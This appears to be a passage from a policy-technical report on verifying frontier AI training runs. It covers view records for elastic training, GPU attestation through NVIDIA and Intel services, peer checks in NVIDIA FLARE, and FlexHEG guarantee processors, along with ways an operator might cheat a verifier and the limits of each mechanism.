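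Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, using one or two GPUs. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The verifier doesn't need special hardware or a copy of the training program, but it has to trust that the operator can't copy or alter the recording software. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the software's code to prevent this. They had an AI agent attack it for eight hours without success, but they acknowledge that this doesn't replace a professional security audit. A government could also try much harder than the agent did. In a cluster with secure attestation, protected hardware could perhaps run the recording software instead.

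The paper doesn't discuss changing rosters, and its design doesn't handle them as it stands. The entries contain no device identities, so a chain's validity doesn't depend on which machines did the work. One training program applies to the entire run, which rules out updates like ByteDance's. Most importantly, the verifier must reject any run that stops early, so at one failure every 18 minutes, hardly any large run would pass.

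Liu and Sharma include the last rule because, without it, an operator could stop whenever the software selected a false step and then start again. The same problem would return in elastic training if each view had its own chain, even if the view records linked the chains. An operator that wanted to insert 300 false steps would expect the software to select about three of them. It could stage a crash each time, discard the step and continue in a new view, and the three extra crashes would go unnoticed among 80 a day.

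A crash must therefore not cancel a replay. The view record could name the selected step, and a surviving replica could replay it before training resumed. If a power failure destroyed every copy of the old state, the verifier could at least count the missed replays. If 80 crashes a day each interrupt one step and the software selects 1% of steps for replay, an honest operator should lose fewer than one selected step a day on average.

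### More changes than anyone can review

A computer can easily check 160 records a day, and it could also handle the nearly 6,000 a day that would result if membership changed every 15 seconds, as in PyTorch's most extreme test. Inspecting parts, questioning staff and repeating views take much longer. Inspectors who can investigate two departures a day would cover 2.5% of them if there were 80 departures a day, but only 0.25% if there were 800. An operator could therefore hide a false departure by causing many harmless ones.

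The verifier could require that a fixed share of departures be investigated, but this would make frequent changes burdensome for both sides. A limit on unexplained time, as in compute accounting, seems more practical. Every hour a machine spends outside the run would count against the limit, whatever reason the operator gave. At 800 failures a day, ten-minute absences would add up to enough compute to train a 10²⁵-operation model in about a week instead of 75 days, so the operator would reach the limit ten times sooner.

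An honest operator with unreliable hardware could reach it as well. The operator would then have to document what its absent machines had been doing, using meter readings, attested diagnostic programs or broken parts for inspection. The verifier could focus its limited time on checking that documentation.

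## Can current chips and attestation services produce such records?

Current chips can already supply the device identities and firmware measurements for a view record, one server at a time, and NVIDIA is extending this to whole racks. But only the operator's software can report which servers trained together and during which steps.

### From one GPU to a rack

In the simplest arrangement, a server's processor isolates a virtual machine from the server's other software and gives it one GPU. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe this mode for Hopper chips and list support for several such virtual machines on one server. An eight-GPU server could therefore look like eight separate machines to a verifier.

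Another Hopper mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. According to NVIDIA, attestation then also measures the switches, but the mode leaves NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted. Google Cloud has an attestation type for this combination of GPUs and switches. On the newer Blackwell servers, up to eight GPUs can work together with NVLink encryption, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

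The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, fills a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and says it is in full production. These are the manufacturer's claims about what the rack protects, and they don't establish what evidence a verifier would receive.

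In the summary of a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) say it is difficult to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system, and to bind separate components together so that relay and substitution attacks fail. In a relay attack, a server passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU somewhere else and returns that GPU's answer. All the signatures are valid, but the roster then lists a GPU that isn't in the server.

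A rack also contains many parts that need checking. For a switch system alone, NVIDIA lists separate signed measurements for the switch firmware, the management controller, a programmable chip and the processor's start-up firmware.

| What a verifier can check together | Does the result name the devices? | Does it cover the links? | What a reset or replacement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU | Yes | No | A new report from that GPU |
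| A Hopper server with 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Yes, with separate measurements for GPUs and switches | It measures the switches, but NVLink traffic is unencrypted | New reports from the affected chips |
| A Blackwell server with 8 GPUs and its processor | Yes, each GPU has an identifier | The server can encrypt NVLink, but Intel's sample GPU entries don't mention it | A new token for the server |
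| A Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Not specified on the product page | NVIDIA includes the links in the protected domain | Possibly new evidence from the whole rack |

The last column reflects that old evidence doesn't cover a rebooted or replacement GPU. Requiring a whole rack to attest after every repair would add little work, because a rebuilt replica of 6,125 GPUs already fills about 85 racks.

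### A token for a processor and eight GPUs

A roster entry in the proposed record lists one server's processor and eight GPUs. Trust Authority, an attestation service that Intel (2026) runs, produces something close to this:

1. Software on the server collects evidence from the processor's protected virtual machine and from up to eight GPUs.
2. Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the rest to NVIDIA.
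3. NVIDIA compares each GPU's evidence with its reference values and returns a signed result.
4. Intel checks the certificate behind that result and embeds the result in its own signed token.

The token contains one pass-or-fail verdict for all the GPUs, followed by a separate entry for each. Each entry resembles NVIDIA's verdict on a single GPU and includes that GPU's identifier.

The sample GPU entries have no field for switches or links. Intel also allows the GPU to be "local or remote", so a token doesn't by itself prove that a GPU and a processor are in the same server. The processor and GPU exchange keys for an encrypted channel, though, and an approved program inside the virtual machine could make a relay attack harder by checking that the GPU on this channel is the one that attested.

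A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 such tokens, and nothing in them connects one server with another. The nonce could provide part of that connection. In Intel's sample, both GPUs carry the same nonce, which shows that they answered the same request. A nonce is 32 bytes long, the same length as a common type of hash, so the operator could compute one for each replica that joins:

nonce = hash(latest witness signature ‖ run identifier ‖ view number ‖ replica name).

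All the servers in replica A.2 would then sign the same value, which would tie their evidence to one view change and prevent anyone from reusing it for another run or view. The evidence would not show that the servers ever exchanged a gradient. The verifier's nonce in Intel's composite exchange can also expire, so Intel might have to change its service to accept a value computed this way. Software could then put the Merkle root of a replica's tokens into the free data field of torchft's quorum object.

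### Can attestation keep up with the failures?

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so its published tests measure how fast a model runs in confidential mode and exclude attestation time. On Blackwell servers, confidential mode reduced the throughput of a trained model by 1% to 7.5%. The effect on training could be different, because GPUs exchange far more data with other servers during training.

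Machines would start up many times during an elastic run. If each request covers eight GPUs, a returning replica of 6,125 GPUs needs 766 requests to Intel's service. At 80 failures a day, that is about 61,000 requests a day. The servers can attest in parallel while the rest of the replica reboots, so even a one-minute attestation would fit within the ten-minute rebuild.

The online services are a bigger concern. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel won't issue a token, and the nonce may expire in the meantime. NVIDIA may also rate-limit customers without an access key. If every replica had to attest before it rejoined, an hour's outage would keep about three replicas out of training. Intel offers the option of checking GPU evidence with local software, but the software still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A verifier could reduce the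 risk by accepting recent copies of both.

A single unsupported GPU can also keep a whole server from being attested. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires that either all of a server's GPUs run in confidential mode or none do. One version of Intel's evidence-collecting software returns an error if any GPU in the system is of an unsupported type. Technicians would have to check replacement parts for compatibility before installing them.

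Fresh checks during training seem possible, since the GPU's driver can collect evidence on request. Briefly pausing all GPUs between two steps would take little time, as with the self-checks in swarm protocols, but somebody would have to measure the effect on a busy training job.

### Protection from the wrong party

Vendors developed confidential computing mainly to protect customers from whoever runs the servers. A verifier often needs to guard against the customer instead, because the customer is the AI company whose claims it wants to check.

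The difference is clearest in Confidential Bare Metal, an option for AI companies that control a dedicated server and all the software on it. Jiemian News (2026), a Chinese outlet, dates the option's launch to 21 October 2026. The server's owner can't see the model, but NVIDIA notes that the customer's host software and administrators "remain trusted". Those administrators work for the party that a regulator would be checking. The chips' identities and firmware measurements would still be useful, but the verifier would have little protection against a changed training program.

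A confidential virtual machine offers more protection, because it keeps out the server's other software. The verifier could approve the machine's contents in advance and compare them with the attested measurement. The approved version would also have to prevent the operator's staff from logging in and changing the program afterwards.

Frequent code updates make this harder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a method from EQTY Lab that might help. Keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, together with a session key. The session key then signs any code or data the system loads later. Each new version from ByteDance's 32 code changes in three months would appear as another signed entry, and the view record could include its hash.

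Petrie and Aarne doubt that software protected in this way can withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access. They write that NVIDIA doesn't claim security against sophisticated physical tampering. They think the protection may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack the hardware. A state that hosts the data centre could hide such an effort more easily, so a treaty body would also need seals, cameras or other ways to detect tampering.

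### Peer checks in NVIDIA FLARE

Training participants can also check one another. NVIDIA FLARE is software for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes how the participants, a central server and its clients, exchange attestation tokens:

1. Each participant generates a token about its own hardware and software when it starts up.
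2. A client sends its token to the server when it registers.
3. Once somebody has submitted a job and the software has scheduled it, the server checks the tokens of the clients chosen for that job.
4. If all the tokens pass, the server sends them to the clients. Each client applies its own security policy to the server's token and to those of the other clients.
5. A client that distrusts another participant can decline the job, and the server then leaves it out. The scheduler decides whether enough participants and resources remain.

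All these checks take place before training begins. A new client presents a token when it registers, but the procedure doesn't include a round of checks when a client joins a running job. Participants also generate their tokens at start-up, so a client that has been waiting for weeks could present a token that is weeks old.

An elastic cluster could repeat steps 3 to 5 at every view change. When replica A returned, the leaders of B, C and D would check the tokens of A's 1,024 servers and then sign the view record. The same procedure could include SENTRA's rule that a node must attest before it receives any data.

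In FLARE, however, the participants can be separate organisations with reasons to protect themselves from each other. The replicas in a large training run all belong to one operator, so the verifier could add a small server of its own to the group. The server would not train, but would receive every newcomer's tokens and sign the record if the tokens satisfied the verifier's policy. The operator could let replicas train for a limited time before the signature arrived, so that a fault in the server would not stop the run.

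### A judgement from April 2026

Ansari concluded in April 2026 that trusted execution suits bounded, single-GPU checks better than full frontier training runs until cluster-wide support is ready for production. Ansari reasoned that GPU confidential computing did not yet support workloads that use several GPUs, citing an earlier paper on hardware-enabled guarantees.

That premise was already out of date. A month earlier, the cloud company Corvex (2026) had announced production use of confidential computing on Blackwell servers, with encrypted NVLink and attestation through Intel's service. The announcement is a press release and doesn't give the number of servers, but it is consistent with NVIDIA's and Intel's technical documents, which describe protecting and attesting up to eight GPUs together.

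The limit is now therefore a server rather than a GPU, and Vera Rubin may raise it to a rack. Ansari's broader conclusion still holds, because a rack contains 0.07% of the GPUs in a 100,000-GPU cluster. A verifier would have to combine evidence from about 1,400 racks, and would still rely on the operator's software to learn which racks had worked together.

Ansari also rated trusted execution as needing further research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. This rating still seems right despite the newer products, because attesting more GPUs at once doesn't make any of them harder to tamper with.

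### A guarantee processor on the network card

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a separate checking device to each AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne divide the device into two parts. The Guarantee Processor is a small chip whose design outsiders can audit. It observes the accelerator's work, checks whether that work follows an agreed rule and signs a certificate stating the result, so the details of the model can stay private. The Secure Enclosure either reveals physical tampering or disables the accelerator in response.

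The most useful version for view records is what Petrie and Aarne call an "Interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through a buffer that the Guarantee Processor can access. They suggest building it into the network card, which connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the cluster. Modern cards can already run programs and encrypt traffic while handling up to 100 gigabytes per second. Other companies can also make these cards, so the design might not have to wait for a new generation of GPUs.

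The devices would encrypt the traffic between them and authenticate its source. Someone with access to the cable could then not read the data or impersonate another device. Authentication would also let the devices apply one rule to a workload running on many accelerators. Petrie and Aarne's main example is counting the operations in a training run.

A view record could combine the devices' claims in the following way, which is one possible design:

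1. At the start of a view, every network card receives the view number. It accepts connections only from cards with valid certificates.
2. During the view, the card counts the data that it exchanges with each neighbour and the operations that its accelerator performs.
3. At the end, it signs a short statement with these totals and the neighbours' identities.
4. The operator's software collects the statements and adds up the operations, counting each device once.
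5. The verifier compares the two ends of every connection. If one card reports sending 100 gigabytes to another, the second card must report receiving them.

If the operator tried to hide an accelerator that had exchanged gradients by removing its statement, its neighbours' statements would still list it. The verifier would then rely on connections that the devices observed, rather than on the operator's list, for the roster.

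The cards might even detect a replica that is catching up. In Meta's ring, such a replica contributes zeros, so it passes on its neighbour's partial sums unchanged. For a model with 2 trillion weights and 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, a GPU sends about 0.9 gigabytes per step, so the card could compare the incoming and outgoing numbers well within 20 seconds. A dishonest operator could defeat this test by adding tiny random numbers.

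Network cards would miss some of the traffic, because GPUs in the same server or rack can exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the cards. A card would also need to read GPU memory to compute its own digest of the model state. But as Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from reading this memory directly, so NVIDIA might have to change that mode.

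Frequent repairs are another difficulty. The enclosure could surround a chip, a circuit board, several accelerators or an entire rack. If it surrounded a rack, technicians might have to open as many as 80 of the cluster's 1,400 racks every day. One type of enclosure has a secret key that depends on its physical properties and is lost when somebody opens it. A rack with such an enclosure would have a new identity after every repair, and the view record would need to link it to the old one. With smaller enclosures, each repair would affect fewer accelerators, but more of the data between chips would need encryption.

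Petrie and Aarne hoped that FlexHEG could be ready for large-scale use by 2027. If manufacturers built it into new accelerators, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the work to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding devices to existing accelerators would be faster, but the early prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures only power. Ansari lists FlexHEG among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

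### What the hardware can vouch for

Hardware can support an entry in the view record directly by measuring the fact itself, as it does for firmware. It can also support an entry indirectly if the coordinator runs in a confidential virtual machine. An attestation can then show that an approved program wrote the entry, although other machines may have given that program false information. The table's middle column covers only direct support.

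| Field | Can today's hardware vouch for it? | What FlexHEG network cards might add |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | No, but chips can sign a nonce derived from it | Cards could reject traffic from other runs |
| View number | No, but the same nonce can include it | Every card signs the number |
| Previous hash | No, the operator's software supplies it and the verifier checks it | Nothing |
| Roster root | Partly: chips prove their identities, but software decides which ones to list | A list of devices that actually exchanged data |
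| Changes and reasons | Partly: newcomers can attest, but software gives the reasons | The time when a device's connections ended |
| First step | No, only software | A count of gradient exchanges |
| Parallel layout | No, only software | The connections between servers, which reveal part of the layout |
| State digest | No, only software | An independent digest, if the card can read GPU memory |
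| Evidence root | Yes for the evidence, while software builds the tree | Evidence about the cards themselves |
| Software measurements | Yes for firmware and driver; for the training program and settings only if the attested measurements include them | A check on whether the program follows an agreed rule |
| Opening time | No, but a witness can date the record | A time from the card's protected clock |
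| Last committed step | No, only software | Little, because the optimizer changes the weights on the GPU |
| Roles | No, only software | Signs that a replica contributed only zeros |
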